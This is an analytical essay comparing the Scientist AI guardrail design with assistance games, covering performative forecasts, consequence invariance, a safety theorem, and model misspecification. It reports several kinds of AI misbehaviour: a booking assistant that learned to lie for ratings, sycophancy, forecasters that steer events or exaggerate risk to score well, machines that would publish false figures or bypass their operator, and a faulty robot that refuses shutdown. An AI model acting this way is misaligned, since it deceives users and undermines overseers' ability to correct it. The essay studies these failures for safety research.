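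However, most sycophancy may not come from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose more in a later stage, from 82% to 94%, although that stage rewarded answers a program could check.

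These results are compatible, since Shapira and colleagues predict an increase only when the reward favours agreement. Yang and colleagues tested small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the preference data they used may differ from the ratings commercial chatbots receive. But their study is good evidence that a model can learn flattery by imitating text, so sycophancy is weak evidence that a model has learned to influence people for reward. The booking assistant is stronger evidence, because its lying emerged during training on user ratings.

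### Taking the incentive away

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general remedy. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their agent gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing the delicate part. It evaluates a plan by calculating the reward as if that part had developed the way it would have under some default behaviour.

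In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path is worth 1 and a short one is worth 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the robot evaluates its plans as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

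At the plant, the designers could treat the operator's preferences as delicate. The machine would then evaluate the campaign using the preferences she would have had without it. The campaign would add nothing to the expected value of asking, which is 6, so any cost would be a reason not to run it.

This removes the incentive to change her preferences, but the system can still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system and reduced the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, and the researchers know of no general way to prove this.

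The method also needs a causal model and a choice of default behaviour. Over more than one step, designers can't determine the effects it has to calculate from experiments alone, so they must rely on simulations or further assumptions. Carroll and colleagues class this approach under "natural shifts", which rules out helping people improve on how their preferences would have changed anyway. That would be a serious limitation for a tutor or a therapist.

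Designers must also decide which parts of a person's mind to protect. Suppose again that the cleaning agent is harmless, and that the machine has evidence of this but the operator doesn't. If designers treat only her preferences as delicate, the machine has an incentive to show her the evidence, but it may also have an incentive to mislead her about the chemistry another time. Treating her beliefs as delicate too would remove both the incentive to mislead her and the incentive to tell her the truth.

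## Whether a predictor without goals can still steer events

The Predictor in Scientist AI has no payoff to increase, so it lacks the reason an assistance-game machine may have to change its operator's beliefs. But people read its answers and act on them. If it puts the chance of dead fish at 10%, the plant may postpone the flush, and the fish live. Such a system could come to favour some of these effects over others, even though nobody gave it a goal.

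### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction is *performative* if it triggers actions that change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), such effects occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

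Bank runs are a simple case, because depositors rush to withdraw their money when they expect others to do the same. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run next week. With no forecast, the chance of a run is 20%. A forecast below 50% reassures depositors and lowers the chance to 10%, while a forecast of 50% or more frightens them and raises it to 95%.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Does the forecast come true? | Expected squared error |
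|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.10 | Yes | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.10 | No | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.95 | No | 0.250 |
| 95% | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0475 |

Two forecasts of a bank run, 10% and 95%, are *self-consistent*, meaning that each is correct once people have read it. The AI could honestly publish either, but a run is more than nine times as likely after the 95% forecast. Choosing between them influences the bank's future, and requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the AI publishes.

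The last column suggests how an AI might come to prefer one of them. Squared error is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run counts as 0. If training rewards the AI for low error on events that it influences, it will favour the 95% forecast and so cause the bank to fail, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than a week that will probably be calm.

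Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast does affect the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is usually not self-consistent, meaning that it doesn't match the probability that results from publishing it. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the chance of a bank run 0.3 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent forecast is 60%, with an expected squared error of 0.24. Publishing 100% raises the true chance to 80% and lowers the expected error to 0.20, so an AI rewarded for its score would exaggerate the risk.

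Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistent. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, and still give higher scores to some self-consistent forecasts than to others. The researchers also proved that no such rule exists for questions with three or more outcomes.

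Refusing to act on a forecast that would lead to disaster would not always prevent the disaster. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that such refusals would give a predictor of this kind an incentive to look for predictable futures that merely seem good to the people reading about them. People may also have good reason to act on the forecast anyway. A depositor who expects a bank run, for example, has good reason to withdraw her money, even if she would much prefer that nobody did.

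### Answers that nobody reads

One remedy is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a way to do this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Occasionally, an *erasure event* hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the AI for accuracy. The rest of the time, the designers give the AI a reward of zero and switch it off before anyone reads its answer. Because the AI can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by influencing readers.

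For the bank, this AI would answer 20%. Once the newspaper published that, the chance of a run would fall to 10%, so the answer would no longer be correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same effect when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero only when its forecasts stayed hidden.

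Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. This is a serious problem for a forecast of share prices but a smaller one for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the AI's predictions to prove false, because they intend to prevent the harm. They need to know what would go wrong if nobody acted.

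The method also works only for questions whose outcomes an automatic system can check. To learn whether a treatment works, for instance, doctors would have to give it to patients even when an erasure had hidden the answer. The AI's reward still depends on real events, so the design needs a checking system that the AI can't manipulate.

### Publishing an answer as an intervention

Scientist AI treats the publication of an answer as one more event in the world. Instead of asking how likely a run is, a program asks how likely a run would be if the system published the number q, and repeats the question for different values of q. In symbols, it asks for

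Q(run | do(Q̃ = q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and Q̃ is the published answer. The "do" means that something outside the forecast sets the number to q. Normally, a forecast of 95% would suggest that the forecaster had seen alarming accounts. Under "do", the number reveals nothing about the accounts and matters only because of how readers respond to it.

Each of these questions has a single correct answer, given in the second column of the table, so the Predictor has nothing to choose. The scaffold around the Predictor then looks for values of q that satisfy

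q = Q(run | do(Q̃ = q))

and finds 10% and 95%. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit. The rule might be to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, which here is 10%.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the answer that commits to the least about the future, a rule that ignores consequences. If that means the forecast nearest to 50%, it also selects 10% here. But Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent forecasts of a run. Because the rule ignores consequences, it would select 60% there, making a run six times as likely as it would be with the 10% forecast.

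Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose that a forecast of 50% or more for a bank run prompts the central bank to step in, which cuts the chance of a run to 5%. After a lower forecast, the central bank stays away and the chance is 70%. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then publish the number closest to being self-consistent. Here that number is just under 50%, which leaves the bank with a 70% chance of a run that a higher forecast would have cut to 5%. In a case like this, a rule that limits harm would do better than one that maximizes accuracy.

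Heitzig would rather remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities. The set must contain every probability that could result from readers acting on some, all, or none of it, and no others. The system reports the smallest set that qualifies. At the first bank, the set must include 20%, the chance if readers ignore the answer. It must also include 10%, because seeing 20% reassures readers and lowers the chance to 10%. If seeing both numbers also reassures them, the set is complete.

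This answer leaves out 95%, although that forecast would also come true. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-consistent forecast, but expressed as a range, it would run from 10% to 95% here and give depositors little information. Either version removes the system's choice, but its designers still have to decide which one to use.

All these rules depend on accurate answers to the "what if you published q" questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this accuracy is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

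### What consequence invariance forbids

An audited rule is of little use if the Predictor's estimates are already biased towards one outcome. *Consequence invariance* is meant to keep training from teaching the Predictor this bias. Informally, it requires that training never reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about.

Designers can break this rule without noticing. Suppose a company trains two versions of its forecaster that do equally well on historical data. It tries each on real banks for a month and keeps the one with the smaller error. If one version tends to publish a 95% chance of a run where the other publishes 10%, the company will probably keep the first version, whose forecasts cause runs.

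Under consequence invariance, the company must use a fixed set of data to choose between the versions. It may add the month's events to the data for a later round of training, as ordinary records to be explained. The Predictor can still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Training may penalise it for giving a run a probability that the data don't support, but not for causing one.

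The formal version is a symmetry. Imagine that someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow. A Predictor with no stake in the result should give the same answers if "heads" and "tails" trade places, so it must give each a probability of 0.5. More generally, let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all the prior probabilities. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

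Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every question that the system can express both before and after the reshuffling.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has this symmetry. A network with random initial settings almost certainly lacks it, so they instead require the training process to have it, which means each training step must treat a Predictor and its reshuffled version alike. Training that rewarded a Predictor for making heads more likely would break this requirement, because after the reshuffling it would have to reward making tails more likely. They describe the requirement as strong and hard to test from a system's behaviour, and leave its exact relation to the informal rule to future work.

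### Steering a random walk

Their main example shows how a forecaster could steer events without ever being wrong. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in this range is self-consistent.

A forecaster that wanted the marker at +10 could publish a 3/4 chance of a move to the right whenever the marker was left of +10, and a 1/4 chance whenever it was right of +10. The marker would drift to +10 and stay nearby, and all the forecasts would be correct.

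Consequence invariance rules out such steering. Swapping left and right rearranges future outcomes without changing the prior probabilities, so the forecast for "right" at any position must equal the forecast for "left" at its mirror image. If the Predictor publishes 3/4 for "right" at +3, it must publish 1/4 for "right" at −3, whereas a forecaster aiming for +10 would publish 3/4 at both.

The paper states two limits to this protection. A Predictor that always nudged the marker back to 0 would pass the test, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many symmetries exchange the target with another outcome that the system's language can describe, and the paper doesn't analyse this.

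The second limit could matter a great deal outside toy examples. A bank run and a quiet week differ in many ways, and past evidence bears on most of them. There may be no reshuffling that swaps the two and preserves the prior. If so, the symmetry does not restrict the choice between 10% and 95%. The informal rule still forbids training a Predictor to prefer one, and the scaffold must still use its own rule to choose between them.

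### The 2026 safety theorem

An exact posterior would have no goals, but real training stops before reaching it. Training might stop at a Predictor that makes dangerous errors, and the paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

The theorem concerns a particular harm that people have specified. A Predictor is *dangerous* if, even behind its guardrail, its answers would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. The paper sorts Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, a measure of how far they are from the honest posterior. It proves that, at every step of training,

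P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

*R_shell* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random. *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. If *R_shell* is at most one in a million and *C_bad* is at most 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 10,000.

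The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed this bound either. The theorem reduces the safety question to whether the two factors are small. The paper argues that they are but doesn't prove it.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. For this to happen, the Predictor would have to misjudge about 100 critical messages per user, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

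Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors are often far from independent. A network that had never learned to recognise gradual manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, so the dangerous share could be much closer to 1 in 100 than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be common if harmful errors line up with directions in which a network can change a lot without affecting its loss.

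They argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards harm. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if danger happened to correlate with something training responds to. They expect this effect to be too weak to offset the rarity of dangerous Predictors.

Nobody can calculate either factor for a real system. Measuring R_shell directly is especially hard, because it includes networks that predict well by luck before any training, and these almost never turn up. Bengio and colleagues propose tests in which researchers would train many Predictors, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

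A small R_shell is also much less plausible when one answer can cause harm. A bank run needs only one published number and perhaps one mistaken guardrail estimate. The paper's argument is about harms that need sustained deception, such as escaping human oversight, so it gives little reason to expect safety here.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but also that the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The claim of no trade-off is plausible for harms that require the Predictor to give many false answers. It doesn't hold for performative predictions, since a forecast that a bank run is 95% likely can be accurate and also cause the run.

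The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse, such as a speculator asking which forecast would start a run and then publishing it. It also doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor, or several Predictors interacting, such as two newspapers' forecasters each responding to the other's latest number.

The paper also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the results, and that a guardrail using the honest posterior would be safe enough over the system's entire deployment.

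### Goals that could get in anyway

Researchers have long worried that training could produce an *inner optimiser*, a hidden process that plans towards its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem covers dangerous Predictors regardless of what makes them dangerous. They also require training to include enough of the questions a guardrail would use, so that lies in response to them raise the loss.

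This is a reasonable answer, but it requires a stronger assumption about C_bad. An inner optimiser is a compact way to coordinate thousands of errors, so counting the errors separately may overstate how rare such an optimiser is. Some planning ability would also help an honest Predictor, which has to predict what chess players, companies and other AIs will do. Training could therefore produce most of the components of an agent simply because they improve prediction. Whether it would also produce a goal that directs them is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

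Goals could also come from human text, and contextualization is meant to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues add that the posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without being one. If the evidence suggested that a hidden agent was scheming, an honest Predictor would estimate a higher chance of harm, and its guardrail would become more cautious. This argument depends on how well contextualization works.

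Some critics doubt that the distinction between predictors and agents matters much. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but if someone relabels its outputs as "moves" and plays the highest-rated one, the same program becomes a chess player without any change to its internals.

Defenders of the distinction can agree that the program and the person playing its moves together make an agent, and still hold that safety depends on how training selected the outputs. A powerful agent's outputs are dangerous because training selected them for their effects, so the agent will adjust them if people try to prevent those effects. A classifier trained only on the quality of moves gives a move the same rating whether or not anyone intends to play it, so nothing in its training favors misleading people who plan to ignore its advice.

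The reply works for a single question with a definite answer, but is weaker when people follow the outputs automatically. If engineers ask for the best code for a robot and install whatever they get, the predictor and engineers together push the world towards whatever "best" meant. Performative questions are another exception, because their correct answers depend on what people do with them.

The last worry is that companies have a commercial reason to train forecasters on live results, since these may well sell better than forecasters trained only on fixed data. Customers also want systems that act. Bengio and colleagues would leave any action to the scaffold. They accept that training the Predictor on feedback from its own effects would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove.

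In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Bengio said that leading AI companies were so focused on short-term competition that they concentrated on small changes to their current methods. He argued that technical safety wasn't enough and called for international agreements. Such agreements would have to cover more than training, because if customers keep buying whichever forecaster brings them the best results, the market will select Predictors for their consequences even if every company trains on fixed data. This selection would be slower and cruder than reinforcement learning, but no rule in one company's training process can prevent it.

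### Influence by design

The machine in an assistance game chooses actions for their effects, so the design does not try to remove its influence. Suppose a regulator uses such a machine to decide what forecast to publish about the first bank. The machine assigns an 80% probability to her wanting to save the bank, in which case a run is worth −10 to her. Otherwise, she wants a weak bank to close, and a run is worth +10. The expected value of a run is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10 = −6.

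Publishing 10% is therefore worth 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, and publishing 95% is worth −5.7, so the machine prefers 10%, as the Scientist AI scaffold does. Now suppose announcing 1% would calm depositors even more and lower the chance of a run to 5%. That would be worth −0.3, so the machine would announce the false figure unless the regulator also cared about honest figures. The scaffold would reject 1% because the actual chance would be 5%.

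If the machine became convinced that the regulator wanted the bank to close, it would publish a forecast of 95%. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask her first but doesn't make its forecasts neutral, because how it influences depositors depends on its estimate of what she wants.

The scaffold's rule of preferring the less harmful forecast also picks an answer for its effect, but people write the rule beforehand, and it can choose only among forecasts that would come true. The rule doesn't change as the system learns about the regulator, so a wrong estimate of her wishes can't lead the system to start a bank run. But if closing the bank were the better outcome, the scaffold would keep publishing 10% until someone rewrote the rule.

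## What happens when the model of people or of the world is wrong

The machine that advised the bank regulator relied on an estimate of what she wanted, and the Scientist AI scaffold relied on an estimate of how depositors would react. More evidence should improve both estimates, but only if the truth is among the system's hypotheses. *Misspecification* means that the truth is missing from those hypotheses. Proofs about both designs usually assume *realizability*, which means that the true theory is in the hypothesis set and has a prior probability above zero.

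### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose the water plant's operator cares about the fish and would veto a flush, but opens the fast outlet on half of all mornings because a factory downstream needs water early on those days. The machine's model omits the factory and includes only the two operator types from before, neither of which describes her: θA, who opens the slow outlet on 27% of mornings, and θB, who opens it on 88%.

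Each slow morning multiplies the odds of θB against θA by about 3.3 and each fast morning by about 0.16, so one of each multiplies them by about 0.53. After ten slow mornings and ten fast ones, the probability of θA has risen from 0.6 to 0.999, although the machine has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout. At that confidence, it would bypass the operator if it expected her to make a mistake more than about once in 8,000 decisions.

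*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) gives the general pattern. After n observations, the posterior is roughly proportional to

P(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d\*))

Here d(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy), which measures how badly θ predicts the data on average, and d\* is the lowest value of d in the hypothesis set. In the example, d is 0.12 for θA and 0.43 for θB. The posterior depends on the difference between these values, so it concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest d, even if that hypothesis predicts badly.

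That hypothesis may be far from the truth on the question that matters. If several hypotheses are equally bad, the posterior may never settle on one of them, a possibility that *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) also considers. The stated uncertainty can also be wrong. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a range meant to contain the right value 95% of the time may contain it at a rate arbitrarily far from 95%.

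Sometimes the posterior doesn't even find the least bad hypothesis within a reasonable time. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tested a standard method for predicting one number from a list of others. Only four variables mattered, but the method could choose models with up to 50. It also assumed that every data point was equally noisy, but half of the points had no noise and lay exactly where the best model would put them.

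These easy points led the method to choose models with far too many variables, which predicted badly and were overconfident. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed much more data when it could use up to 100 variables. When the assumption about noise was correct, the same method performed excellently and the extra variables did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose the example to cause trouble and that whether real data cause similar problems needs further study.

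### A tired operator presses stop

Suppose the machine asks about the flush at the end of a night shift. The operator is θA and wants it, but when she is tired she presses stop half the time because stopping feels safer. The machine assumes that she gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time. When she presses stop, it calculates the probability of θB as

0.4 × 0.99 / (0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.985

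With a correct model of her tiredness, the result would be about 0.57, and the machine would ask again when she had rested. At 0.985, another question could gain only 0.015 × 10 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.5 that an interruption subtracts from the payoff. So the machine leaves the valves shut and stops asking.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a tired θB operator carelessly approves one flush, the machine raises the probability of θA to about 0.993. It would then bypass an operator whom it modeled as wrong 1% of the time. If it instead modeled a tired θB operator as approving half of all requests, it would put θA at only 0.75 and would still wait for her when she was rested.

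More observations correct some errors of this kind, and Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which ones in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Given unlimited data, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model will correctly identify a person's best action if she chooses it more often than any other. If θA wrongly presses stop on 40% of night shifts, the learner should eventually discover that she wants the flush. If she does so on 60% of them, the learner will conclude that she doesn't want it, and more data will make it more certain of this.

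The learner can rank every possible plan correctly only if the person's mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern, but it doesn't need an accurate estimate of how reliable she is. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour is not robust to any misspecification.

### Reasons the machine can't imagine

An operator may also have reasons that the machine's model leaves out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that decides whether to follow the orders it receives. The robot chooses among ten actions, each with ten features. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights.

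The researchers then gave the robot too many features or too few. With irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more often than a robot with the right model and eventually performed just as well. With features missing, it obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. They recommend including too many features rather than too few.

If a robot's model is missing features, there may be no value of θ that makes the human's order the best choice, and the robot then ignores the order. Suppose the plant's machine models the value of flushing as proportional to the amount of water released. Depending on θ, the best choice is then to flush the whole reservoir or none of it, but never half. If an operator ordered half because the river can dilute only that much, the machine would ignore the order.

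Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence about θ. With the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes, so if it is often no, the robot obeys every order from then on. In their simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The test works for a robot that ignores its prior and picks the θ under which the orders are most likely. Milli and colleagues don't know of a similar test for a robot that uses the full posterior.

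*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a broken robot that would pass a test based on predicting the human. A bug makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. Throughout the trial period it predicts the human perfectly, because she always chooses what it registers as that single action. When it then starts choosing for itself, it always performs the bad version, so if the good version was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

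Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1, with θ equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so nothing it learns about θ can make it choose the safe one. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This takes 2.5 off the average payoff, and all the other games together can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average is negative.

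A shutdown button doesn't help by itself, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe action and then press the button if the robot ignores her. That gives her an average payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation where she could press the button, she loses again.

These numbers show that a robot can be unsure of θ and still be wrongly certain of the formula that contains it, but Carey invented them, so they don't show how often such errors would occur. The off-switch theorem assumes the formula is right. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module whose code people can verify and that works even when the rest of the system is faulty. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks an assistance game could describe such a system, but the paper's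 attempts to remove the incentive don't work reliably.

### How much a small error matters

No model of people will be perfect, so assistance games need small errors in the model to cause only small errors in the inferred objective. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that small errors in the model can cause large ones in the objective. When actions vary continuously, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose objective θ the learner gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by making her depart from the model at exactly the actions the learner sees.

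Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they prove a more encouraging result under an extra assumption. On average over possible data sets, the squared error in θ is at most 2/c times the error in the model of the person, where c is a constant that depends on how behaviour varies with θ. The assumption is roughly that once increasing a reward has made an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make that action attractive again. They found a simple navigation task that violates this seemingly natural assumption.

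Their experiments supported the encouraging result. They simulated people who overestimated their control over events or were short-sighted, then recorded ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers made their model more like these players, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. However, the learner only had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad.

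In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards. By that measure, a reward function with only tiny values is very close to its negative, even though the two rank plans in opposite order. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure from 0 to 1 that is 0 only when two reward functions rank all plans the same way.

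By this measure, the error can be at least 0.5 if the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions affect the world. An error that large means the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the real one. For the Boltzmann model and many others, a tiny change in the observed behaviour can produce an error close to 1.

An example shows why the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose a reward function adds 990 when the reservoir fills up and subtracts 1,000 when it empties the next day. For an operator with a discount factor of 0.99, these terms cancel out (990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0), so a machine can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes them. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.98 would value the pair at 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 and might keep filling and emptying the reservoir to collect that reward. The error would grow with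 the size of the two amounts.

Few people are likely to have preferences with huge positive and negative rewards that happen to cancel out, so these results may have little bearing on ordinary tasks. Designers could exclude such reward functions, as Skalse and Abate suggest, but they would have to be sure that they hadn't excluded the true one. Hong and colleagues' experiments are a better guide to what usually happens in a narrow task with a few unknowns, but they are much weaker evidence about a general-purpose assistant. Hong and colleagues note that some environments greatly amplify small errors in a reward, and a machine that optimises hard may steer towards such situations.

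### A theory that nobody listed

The corresponding problem for a guardrail is a missing theory of the world. In the example so far, the cleaning agent either breaks down harmlessly (τ1) or kills the fish (τ2). Suppose that a third theory, τ3, is true, under which the cleaning agent forms a by-product that fish tolerate but that seeps through the riverbed and poisons the town's wells.

The guardrail's definition of harm covers both people and fish, but its only theories are τ1 and τ2, and both predict clean wells. It lacks τ3, under which fish survive tank tests as often as under τ1. If the fish survive six more tests, the probability of τ2 falls from 0.1 to about 0.0009, which is also the risk estimated by a guardrail that averages over its theories. A cautious guardrail with the same shortlist rule as before drops τ2 and estimates the risk at zero. Both allow a flush that is certain to poison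 the wells.

The proven limits on harm don't apply here, because they assume realizability. If τ3 were on the list, the cautious guardrail might refuse even though nobody had tested a well. Suppose τ3 takes five more bits to state than τ1, which makes it 32 times less probable at the start. The tank tests don't change that ratio, so the probability of τ3 settles at about 0.03 and the theory stays on the shortlist. An averaging guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would still allow the flush. With ten extra bits, the probability of τ3 would be about 0.001, and the cautious guardrail would drop it from the shortlist.

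Bengio and colleagues (2024) say that if the true theory is missing from those considered, the posterior still converges, given independent data, on the theories closest to the true one in relative entropy. They do not extend this result to the limit on harm. Even if the same argument applied there, it would limit only the harm that the closest theory predicts, which may be far less than the harm that actually occurs.

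A theory can be closest overall and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster, because relative entropy is an average over the data. Suppose a guardrail has only two theories, both of them false:

| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flush poisons a well (truly 90%) | 1% | 90% |
| Chance that fish survive a tank test (truly 90%) | 90% | 88% |
| Average penalty per record | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |

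The penalties are based on the assumption that one record in ten comes from a tank test and one in 100,000 from a well after a flush. The first theory has the smaller penalty, so the posterior converges on it. After 100,000 records, the evidence favours it by about ten million to one, although only about one of those records comes from a well.

*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) notes that relative entropy is particularly sensitive to outliers and contaminated data, so the theory closest by that measure may not be a meaningful one.

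### Whether a rich enough language solves the problem

LawZero can reply that Scientist AI won't have to choose from a short list of theories. It builds its theories from statements in natural language, mathematics and code, so they can cover all known science and anything else a scientist could write down, including τ3, which is easy to state in English. This range is an advantage over an assistance game in which designers choose the features of θ by hand.

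But the system can overlook a theory it can express. It has to find the statement about the wells among an astronomical number of possible statements. Bengio and colleagues list the search for a cautious theory as an open problem, along with the computing power needed to estimate the posterior. They also worry that an agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit errors in the learned estimates. Such an agent would tend to propose the plans whose dangers the guardrail had missed.

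The partial theories that Bengio and colleagues suggest might make the search easier. A theory about riverbeds and wells could be enough to block the flush, even if it left out fish. But Bengio and colleagues haven't yet proved a limit on harm for partial theories.

Passive data create a separate difficulty. If nobody has sampled a well after a flush, τ1 and τ3 fit the records equally. The Predictor has no goal of collecting a sample, and more computing power wouldn't supply one. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, but their safety theorem uses that posterior to measure danger. A Predictor that matched it perfectly could therefore count as safe even if its guardrail allowed the flush that poisons the wells.

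### Each design needs both models

Scientist AI needs a model of people wherever harm depends on how they respond. A guardrail for a chatbot has to predict how a vulnerable user will react to a message. At the plant, a guardrail that relies on warning the town to boil its water has to predict how many people will read and follow the warning. Scientist AI can misjudge these people in the same ways that an assistance-game machine misjudges its operator.

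Even its model of chemistry depends on a model of people, because most of its records are things that people have said. Suppose ten reports describe the cleaning agent as harmless, and each report is twice as likely if the agent is harmless as if it is not. If the reports are independent, they reduce the probability of τ2 from 0.1 to about 0.0001. If nine of them were copied from the first, the ten count as one report, and the probability falls only to about 0.053. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 should then refuse the flush, but it will allow the flush if it wrongly treats the reports as independent.

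An assistance game also needs a model of the world, both to choose actions and to allow for an operator who is mistaken about, say, how silt affects fish. Hong and colleagues prove a limit on how much the machine's errors about the operator's beliefs can distort its predictions of her behaviour, but the limit is weak when the operator plans far ahead. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it allows the prediction error to be up to 400 times the error about her beliefs.

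### Noticing the mistake

The two designs tend to fail in different ways:

| | Assistance game with a wrong model of people | Guardrail with a wrong model of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failure | Confidently serves an objective the person doesn't have | Confidently clears an action that does harm |
| At the plant | Flushes without asking an operator who would object | Allows the flush that poisons the wells |
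| Likely first sign | The person complains or behaves unexpectedly | The harm itself |
| Why evidence may not correct it | The machine interprets complaints using the same wrong model | Nobody has collected data where the theories are wrong |

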